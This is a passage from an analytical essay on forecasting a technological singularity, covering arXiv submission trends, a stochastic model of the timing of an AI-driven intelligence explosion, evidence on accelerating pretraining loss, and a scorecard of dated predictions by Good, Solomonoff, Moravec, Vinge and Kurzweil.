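| 2026 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2027 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| 2028 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| 2030 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 2032 | 21 | 5.2 |
| 2033 | 98 | 6.6 |

If the count rises by less in 2026 than it did in 2025, that will be early evidence against the 2034 curve. A rise about 27% larger than the 2025 rise would fit that curve and the exponential equally well, and with real data the two would be hard to tell apart before about 2030.

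Refitting the date every year would also help. Mathematicians do something similar when they look for singularities in the equations of fluid flow. In *Potentially Singular Solutions of the 3D Incompressible Euler Equations* (2013), a fit succeeds only if the estimated times converge on one finite value as the simulation becomes finer, and the paper notes that careless line fitting has produced false singularities. A date that stayed near 2034 as new data came in would be evidence for Pedersen's curve, while one that kept moving later, as the population date has since the 1970s, would be evidence against it.

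Unfortunately, a new limit on arXiv submissions has changed what the count measures. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send in only two papers a month, and Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a stopgap. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and Boboris attributed part of the growth to AI tools.

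The limit may not reduce submissions much. It applies to the person who submits a paper and not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide the submissions among their members. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the new rule. Still, if submissions slow in 2027, the limit will be one possible reason. The first 12-month total collected entirely under the limit will cover the year ending in September 2027.

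Other rule changes also make the series harder to compare over time. arXiv now takes review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has accepted them, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. Since the summer of 2026, authors who post unchecked AI output have risked a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). Anyone extending Pedersen's count would need to mark these changes and, ideally, leave reviews and position papers out of the earlier years.

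arXiv is itself a small example of an institution under pressure from AI. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. Avasthi complains that the time of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record each month, which is close to Pedersen's idea of machines outrunning human attention. So far arXiv has responded by rationing submissions, and it processed more of them that October than in any month before.

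## How precisely a runaway in AI progress could be dated

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI improving AI. The usual equation for it produces a date in the same way as the 1960 population formula. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how exact that date could be if the equation were right, by keeping the equation but letting improvements arrive at random times. In one of its worked examples, the resulting dates range from under ten months to almost three years.

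### The feedback law

The equation is

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε),

where A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. It comes from an economic model of research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software amounts to more labour, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this gives the first equation, with ε = λ − β.

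Software then improves at a percentage rate of cA^ε. If ε is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, which gives no date for a runaway. If ε is negative, the percentage rate falls as software improves. The rate rises with A only if ε is positive, and A then becomes infinite at a finite date. Von Foerster's equation had the same form, with 1/k in place of ε.

Li and colleagues set ε at 0.39, using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and co-authors. A fairly small change in either number could remove the explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives λ as at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and β = 1.01, ε would be −0.01, and there would be no explosion and so no date to estimate.

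### The range around the expected date

Suppose every improvement doubles A. With ε = 0.39, each doubling speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling should take about 76% as long. If the first should take 4.5 months, the next four should take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. The infinite series of doublings should take 4.22 times as long as the first, or 19.0 months in total.

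These are averages, and the actual waits vary a lot. In the model, the chance of an improvement arriving tomorrow doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited for it. About one wait in twenty is then shorter than 5% of the average, and one in twenty is longer than three times the average. Li and colleagues calculated the exact distribution of the total:

| | Multiple of the current expected doubling time | Months, if that time is 4.5 months |
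|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of arriving sooner | 2.15 | 9.7 |
| Expected time | 4.22 | 19.0 |
| 5% chance of arriving later | 7.10 | 31.9 |

For a start date of 1 January 2027, the expected date would be about 1 August 2028, with a 90% range from October 2027 to August 2029. So even a forecaster who knew the equation and all its constants couldn't confidently name the year.

The phrase "doubling time" is also ambiguous. If growth were perfectly smooth, 4.5 months could describe the growth rate at the start, in which case A would become infinite after 16.65 months. It could also mean the time A actually takes to double as growth speeds up, which would make it 19.0 months.

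### Why the range stays wide

As the date gets closer, the forecast's range narrows in months but not as a share of the time remaining. After each doubling, the process in effect starts over with every expected wait 76% as long as before. After five doublings, for example, the expected doubling time is 1.16 months, and the expected time left is 4.9 months, with a 90% range of 2.5 to 8.3 months. The top of the range is still 3.3 times the bottom, as it was at the start.

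The standard deviation is always 37% of the expected time left. Brée and colleagues found it was about half in their simulated stock market crashes, but much of their uncertainty came from estimating the constants. Here the constants are known, and all the uncertainty comes from chance in future discoveries. In practice, an observer might learn more about the constants over time, which would narrow the range.

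The forecast date also moves even when the model is exactly right. While researchers wait for the next improvement, the expected date slips by a day every day. When the improvement arrives, the date moves earlier by one expected doubling time. A forecaster who postpones the date for a few months may therefore just have been unlucky. But if the model's constants are fixed, the date can't slip by more than a day per day, so such bad luck can't explain a date that slips faster, as the population date did after 1974.

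### How late the proof would come

Li and colleagues also asked how soon anyone could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. They imagined an observer with every advantage, who knows how fast improvements arrived at the start, sees each one as it happens, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to choose between the two explanations, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

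If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs nine of them. By then research runs at about 11 times its original pace, and 17.3 of the expected 19.0 months have passed, leaving only about 9% of the original expected time.

The result depends heavily on how large each improvement is:

| Size of each improvement | Expected time to infinity (months) | 90% range (months) | Improvements needed | Expected time left by then (months) |
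|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

When progress consists of many small steps, random variation in their timing averages out, so the date is more predictable and the acceleration can be detected earlier. If s is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, the evidence of acceleration after n improvements grows roughly as s²n³. For small s, an observer therefore needs about 3.19/s^(2/3) improvements to detect it. Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI research, because the size of an "improvement" has no direct counterpart in the data.

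A real observer would do worse, partly because they wouldn't know the original pace. That probably raises the number of improvements needed by a factor of about 1.6, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If the observer also doesn't know how strong the acceleration is, no fixed number is enough, because a weak enough acceleration looks like steady growth. Observers also see papers and product releases rather than the improvements themselves. For example, it isn't obvious how many new ideas were in the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026. They belonged to only 372 families of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error.

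Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. In the example with doublings, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months (12/2.148), when the expected date is almost two years away. If it starts when the doubling time has fallen to 4.5 months, there is a 14% chance that it won't finish in time. If it waits for the ninth doubling to settle the question, it will probably have between 0.85 and 2.8 months left. The government would do better to start when progress reaches a chosen speed than on a chosen calendar date.

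### An infinite average with a median of 17.3 months

So far ε has been fixed at 0.39. Li and colleagues then let it vary, using an estimate cited by Chan and co-authors that puts the ratio λ/β between 0.727 and 2.094 with 90% probability. An explosion requires a ratio above 1, which has a 74% chance under the distribution they fitted to this range.

If an explosion does happen, the median wait is 17.3 months. (This matches the time to the ninth doubling only by coincidence.) The average wait, however, is infinite. The reason is that the wait is inversely proportional to ε, so very small positive values produce enormous waits:

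| ε | Time until A is infinite, with smooth growth |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months |
| 0.1 | 5.4 years |
| 0.01 | 54 years |
| 0.001 | 541 years |

For long periods, the chance of having to wait more than t months is about 8.67/t. It is 15% for five years and 7.4% for ten. Including waits of up to 20 years, rather than 10, adds about six months to the average, and each further doubling of the limit adds about six more, so with no limit the average wait is infinite.

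An "expected date" is therefore meaningless here, and a forecaster should give a median and a range instead. Even the median could mislead, because it leaves out the 26% chance that no explosion happens. With that chance included, the probability of reaching infinity within 17.3 months is about 37%.

### What delays and limits do

Li and colleagues describe all these figures as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. Their model assumes no shortage of computing power or data, a constant ε, and improvements that are all independent and positive. It also lets the waits between improvements shrink towards zero, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how much depends on that assumption.

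The paper defines the "generation time" as the time one turn of the feedback loop takes, such as designing and training the next model. A quantity can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many turns fit in before that date. If the first turn takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, they all fit within two years, but turns of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on add up to an unlimited time. If turns can't get shorter than some minimum length, the quantity can't reach infinity by any finite date, however much each turn achieves.

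Suppose no doubling in the 4.5-month example can take less than a month. Based on expected waits, the first six doublings take roughly 15 months and the rest take a month each. After 19 months, when A would otherwise have become infinite, it has risen about 500-fold and is growing exponentially. That would still be extraordinary progress, but the curve would no longer imply a particular date.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats a minimum generation time for improvement loops as very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself, but those probably soon stop producing gains if the underlying model doesn't change. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Growth would therefore likely accelerate, then continue as a faster exponential,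 then plateau.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. Any such delay, however short, removes the infinity. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months, so a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain in that time. If half the AI workforce always did work other than research, the explosion would take about 2.6 times as long to arrive. If the share doing other work grew with capability, reaching 47% at ten times today's level and 85% at a thousand times, the explosion would become exponential growth.

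Researchers disagree on whether measurements could date a runaway in advance. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose using records of power, bandwidth and test scores to track how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability. If the rate always grows at least as fast as capability raised to some fixed exponent above one, they can calculate the latest date at which capability would become infinite. But the calculation depends on that pattern continuing beyond the measured range. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, because what happens at higher capability levels could reverse the result. That objection seems right, although a measured slope is still some evidence. Jafari and colleagues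 also expect limits on power and bandwidth to rule out infinite capability in some conditions.

### Looking for acceleration in real data

The most striking recent evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A model that gave every correct fragment a 50% chance would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score zero.

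*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the right fragment used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

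This change is real and large, but it doesn't yet look like the feedback law. A straight line with one bend has no singularity, and the steeper part covered only about nine months. Loss also can't fall below zero, so it can't go to infinity as A does.

In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from about March 2026, close to the bend, as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the decline should slow again once OpenAI has caught up, whereas it should keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up its own development. The next few models may help show which explanation is right.

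Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, makes the same point about reinforcement learning. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges this gap in his post, along with the difficulty of comparing companies and the unknown floor below which loss can't fall.

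Broader measures also show acceleration, but at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it in three of four measures, around the arrival of models trained to reason step by step. A single straight line best fits the fourth, which is based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of comments begun in 2024, separates Epoch's general index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its single change in speed, as it would be if a new training method had reached the two companies at different times. The feedback law, by contrast, implies that progress should keep speeding up.

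Steady progress on either side of a bend is only weak evidence against an explosion already being under way, because even Li and colleagues' ideal observer has to wait a long time. The lines on either side may also be straight only on a particular scale, as they were when Pedersen took logarithms of tokens per dollar.

There is better evidence that AI is doing more of the research. Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August 2026. This figure makes the feedback more plausible, but it measures running time rather than useful research labour and doesn't provide an estimate of ε.

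### From software to institutions

Even a precise date for an explosion in software wouldn't show when a court system or a central bank would fail. The equation contains only A, so it leaves out how an institution uses AI, how much strain it can bear, and how its staff would respond.

The best argument for a connection is that an institution's exact breaking point might hardly matter, because the curve passes every high level at almost the same time near the singularity. In the example with doublings, A should reach 512 times its starting level about 1.7 months before infinity, and a million times about three days before. If an institution's breaking point lies between those levels, then under the model it would fail within a two-month window, though the date of the singularity itself is highly uncertain.

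However, this works only if the waits keep shrinking. If every doubling takes at least one month, the same two levels are about 11 months apart. The breaking point must also be high. An institution whose breaking point was a fourfold rise in A would fail after about eight months, nearly a year before the expected singularity, and one that adapted might not fail at all.

An infinite value can even be harmless, depending on what A measures. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time an AI system runs between mistakes. If that average becomes infinite, it only means the system's accuracy on those tasks has reached 100%. A bank using such a system might simply have fewer errors to correct.

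AI reaches institutions through the products that people buy and use, which may lag well behind the best software in a laboratory. Trouble could also come before the software does, if depositors or employers act on what they expect AI to do. A better estimate of ε would not be enough to date a breakdown, because a forecaster would also need evidence about those reactions and about the institution itself.

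## Dated predictions of a technological singularity since 1965

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The best-known dates for one came from I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. The dates that have passed show how such forecasts go wrong, and two more fall in 2029 and 2030.

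### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that it could design a better machine than itself, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

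He gave other dates before and after that one. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts back to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes four:

| Year of writing | Good's date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | about 1979 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | 1978 | none |
| 1965 | by the end of 2000 | "more probable than not" |
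| 1970 | about 1994 | 10 years either way (1984 to 2004) |

Nobody had built such a machine by 2004, when the last of these ranges ended. Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed his best guess back by 16 years.

The reasoning behind the years was thin. In 1962 Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building one with the intelligence of a baby would mostly be a matter of money, and a "baby Newton" would cost only a little more. He put the price at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He did much better on the design, expecting the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

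### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, predicted a series of milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 "much more likely". Five to ten years later, machines would be able to do useful work on improving themselves and read almost any English text. A few years after that, a machine would have near-human ability in chosen fields. Within about another ten years, machines would match the whole computer science community, and about 11 years later they would far exceed it.

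The transcriber of an online copy of the essay added up these intervals to get the range of 2022 to 2076 shown at the top; Solomonoff didn't add them up himself. If we use only the more likely figures for the first step and count "a few" years as three, the last milestone falls between 2016 and 2044.

The final 11 years come from a pair of equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, then

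dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation describes money buying researchers, and the second describes researchers making computers cheaper. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of size 1 doubles the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, as in the 1960 population formula, even if spending never rises:

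| Yearly spending, as a share of the starting cost of a machine community equal to the human one | Years until c is infinite |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.62 |
| 10% | 11.11 |
| 1% | 21.51 |

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so hardware equal to 10,000 brains would cost $100 billion then and $100 million by 2025. With spending of $10 million a year from 2025, his equations reach infinity in about 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would fail, and claimed only that growth of at least a hundredfold seemed very likely.

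Actual spending allows a rough test. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimates in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the industry is investing perhaps $600 billion in AI this year. With that figure in place of $10 million, the equation reaches infinity in less than two months, even after adjusting for inflation. That isn't happening, so cheap hardware alone doesn't start the process. The equation applies only once a machine can do a computer scientist's job, which depends on software. Solomonoff knew this and called the missing general theory "the most critical bottleneck".

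### Moravec and the price of a brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a brain does. He started with the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

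Moravec later described how his estimates had changed, in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | What would supply them | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | about the same | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories command | late 1990s |
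| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

The first two dates failed because they depended on a government paying for the machine, and none did, whereas the later dates depended only on prices continuing to fall. Between the third estimate and the fourth, the target became a hundred times harder (ten times the power at a tenth of the price), yet the date hardly moved because computing prices had begun to fall faster. The strength of a date based on an exponential price trend is that it moves little even when the target changes a lot. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the date by only 3.3 years.

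The hardware forecast has probably come true early. In remarks on *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, Kurzweil says that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939. By his figures, $1,000 now buys well over 100 trillion calculations a second. That matches Moravec's number but may not match a brain's computing power, because many of these calculations are simpler than the instructions Moravec counted and the retina is an unreliable guide to the rest of the brain.

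Moravec's dates for the robots themselves have not yet passed. Kirkus Reviews quotes the opening of his 1988 book *Mind Children*: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years," which means by 2038. His *Rise of the Robots* predicts that robot brains will "start rivaling human intelligence" by 2050, a later date and a weaker claim.

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had thought computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. According to Muehlhauser, McCarthy asked in 1977 for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and estimated a wait of five to 500 years. Recent progress favours Moravec's view. Wiblin knows of no better explanation for the sudden improvement in AI agents in late 2025 than more data, more computing and more reinforcement learning. But Moravec's method couldn't show how long people would need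 to find software that used the hardware well.

### Vinge's window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern meaning. He opened *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by claiming that "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Later in the paper he wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

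These are two different deadlines. Thirty years from the paper's presentation ended in March 2023, and nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by then, although a defender could argue about whether the "means" existed. The window is better to score because it ends in a fixed year, 2030, while "thirty years from now" can move with the calendar. Vinge added the window because another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years.

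Like Moravec, Vinge relied mainly on the trend in computer hardware. He cited a 1992 workshop where most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost exactly his window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware would match the brain by about 2012 on the first estimate and by about 2058 on the second.

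Vinge also described what people should see if he was wrong, which few forecasters do. In that case, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers wouldn't be able to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Performance hasn't leveled off. According to Wiblin, the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, though the rent for one older Nvidia chip has risen by half since December 2025 because demand outran supply. Continued progress in hardware only weakly supports Vinge, since anyone expecting ordinary growth would also have predicted it.

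Vinge repeated this window in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), so unlike Good, he kept his date. The window closes in 2030, four years from now. People may still disagree about whether he was right, because his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* allowed for a "soft takeoff" lasting years, whose exact beginning and end might be open to debate. If AI passes people in one field after another between 2026 and 2035, some could argue that the singularity arrived by 2030 and others that it didn't.

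### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He says he derived the 2029 date in 1999 from a chart of how much computation a dollar buys, the same kind of data Moravec used.

The 2029 forecast is the best specified of all these because Kurzweil bet on it. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of his bet with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must converse well enough for judges to take it for a person. Barnett (2020) wrote a question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus. It counts a pass at any time before 2030, and forecasters there have put the chance at 85%.

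Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity has much less support. He calls the singularity "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and sets it in the year when newly created machine intelligence will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, a research group, objects that there is no explanation of why the disruption would require a factor of a billion. Kurzweil's own predictions for the early 2030s already seem disruptive enough to qualify.

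Kurzweil's growth curve can't explain why he chose 2045. In an interview published in 2001 as Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century would therefore see 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. With exponential growth, the date depends on the threshold he chooses, and his threshold seems to be flexible. Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him as saying that people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, while the publisher's summary of his 2024 book gives a millionfold by the same year. If intelligence doubled every year, a threshold a thousand times lower should have made the date about ten years earlier.

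Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a physicist whose data Kurzweil used, also disagree about whether the growth will last. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off, but argues that a new and steeper one always takes over. Modis thinks progress as a whole follows an S-curve. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that S-curve forecasts fail too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92% and still rising.

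### A hyperbola hidden in Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil also plotted 27 milestones, compiled by Modis, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. They come closer and closer together, and Kurzweil described the pattern as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took one divided by the gap to the next milestone as the rate of change, and found that a hyperbola fits much better:

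rate = 2.054/(2029 − t).

The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, based on entirely different sources, gives 2027. Korotayev points out that the 1960 population formula gives nearly the same year, and concludes that a simple law has governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years.

The close fit reveals little about the date. The formula says that each gap is about half the time left, so any list whose milestones roughly halve the remaining time will fit it, over nine orders of magnitude. Twenty-two of the milestones are more than 1,000 years old. Moving the singularity by 20 years changes the time remaining at each of those by less than 1.5%, so they can't distinguish 2029 from 2049. That leaves the four most recent gaps:

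| From | To | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | Industrial Revolution | 314 |
| Industrial Revolution | Modern physics, cars and aircraft | 125 |
| Modern physics, cars and aircraft | DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | Internet, human genome | 45 |

Under the formula, the gaps shrink linearly to zero. The first two gaps give a date of 1983, as do the second and third. The third and fourth give 2400.

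The choice of milestones also affects the result. Modis and Panov both made their lists around 2000, when the transistor and the internet were fresh in people's minds. Somebody writing in 1900 might have listed the telegraph, the telephone and electric light separately, and found a singularity in the early twentieth century. Using different books wouldn't correct a shared tendency to overcount recent events.

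Korotayev's curve yields intermediate predictions. Starting from the internet in 1995, the next milestones, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution, fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026. An enthusiast could probably find an AI breakthrough for every one of those years, but that would prove very little because nobody fixed in advance what would count.

Korotayev expects global change to start slowing in the late 2020s and doesn't expect Kurzweil's singularity. The two therefore draw opposite forecasts for the 2030s from the same milestones.

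### How the dates stand

| Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not by the end of 2000 | Failed |
| Good: the same, 1984 to 2004 | Failed |
| Solomonoff: AI far beyond the computer science community, probably 2016 to 2044 | Open |
| Moravec: hardware for a brain at $1,000 by about 2030 | Probably met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec: robots with human intelligence common by 2038 | Open |
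| Vinge: means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Failed, on the natural reading |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: Turing test by 2029 | Open, with written rules |
| Kurzweil: singularity in 2045 | Open, but too vague to grade |

Kurzweil scores himself much higher, claiming 86% accuracy on 147 predictions made since the 1990s, according to Recurrent Ventures. This figure is weak evidence because a forecaster who grades himself decides both what each prediction meant and how near a miss can be and still count as correct. Accuracy on many small predictions about gadgets would also be little guide to the accuracy of a single large one for 2045.

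### Do past failures discredit present dates?

Platt was already raising this objection in 1993, and it has some force. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have expected human-level machines within a few decades, and most of the specific years they named have passed without such machines.

Muehlhauser tested the argument and found that the record of failure is real but smaller than people assume. The worst of the hype came between 1956 and 1973, and some of it is apocryphal. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting machines with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Only 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% expected them to take more than 50 years, which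 means after 2022.

The failures are also not independent. About 70% of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If twenty forecasts fail because they share a mistaken assumption, they count as closer to one failure than twenty.

If something hasn't happened in n years, a rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of it happening within the next m years at m/(n + m + 1). Human-level AI hadn't arrived in the 70 years after 1956, so its chance of arriving by the end of 2030 would be 4/75, or about 5%. This rough estimate is a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows only how old the field is. Anyone who gives a much higher figure has to rely on evidence about current systems.

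There is now a good deal of such evidence. Wiblin reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every four months, and that the best models often finish work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Anthropic says its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code. In July 2026 Wiblin was still a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts three months later.

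Other evidence points the other way. AI does best at tasks a computer can check, and far worse at messy ones. Claude has been running a real shop in San Francisco, and the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. On a test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed a task about 3% of the time. Wiblin doesn't know whether the gap between checkable and messy work is closing, and it seems no one else who has published on it knows either.

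Informed people still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that transformative AI arriving in one to four years would fit existing trends. Wiblin finds fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 but thinks it could take until the mid-2030s. Others in the industry expect superintelligence in 15 to 25 years, between 2041 and 2051.

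These opinions also change quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy expected AI agents to need another decade of work, and by December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin's dates moved about a year earlier between January and July, whereas Good's moved later. A one-year shift in six months is too large for the dates to be considered firm.

If superhuman AI arrives in 2030, Good will still have been wrong about the date, though some people will say he was only early. In 1959 he expected a wait of 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. The actual wait would be 71 years, more than 3.5 times his estimate. Anyone who had planned for 1979 would have gained nothing by it. His account of the mechanism could still prove correct, because the argument that a clever enough machine could design a better one doesn't depend on the year.

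### The critique in *Making AI Inevitable*

Fisher and Severini trace dated predictions of the singularity back further than Good. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology and then to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His curve, like Kurzweil's, was exponential, so it would not actually reach infinity on any date.

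Their main argument is that disputes over such dates are about history and philosophy. Anyone who expects a singularity has to believe that machines can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that new ideas will come faster than new obstacles. Technical knowledge of today's AI can't settle whether any of these beliefs is true. They add that surveys of AI researchers have the same problem, since many respondents probably got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil.

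The argument works well against the predicted date of 2045, and against any date based on the history of the universe. It is weaker against short forecasts, which researchers can check against new models every few months. In January 2025, Fisher and Severini gave weight to signs that progress might stall, such as research productivity halving every 13 years and AI systems degrading when they train on their own output. Neither has prevented the advances since then.

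They also warn that belief in these dates could help bring the event about. If companies and governments think AI that outperforms people is inevitable, each has a reason to build it first. In 1993, Vinge cited the same competition as a reason to be confident that the singularity would come. He argued that it would keep the work going even if every government feared the singularity, and that a law against the work would only ensure that somebody else succeeded first.

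### Predictions of capability and of social rupture

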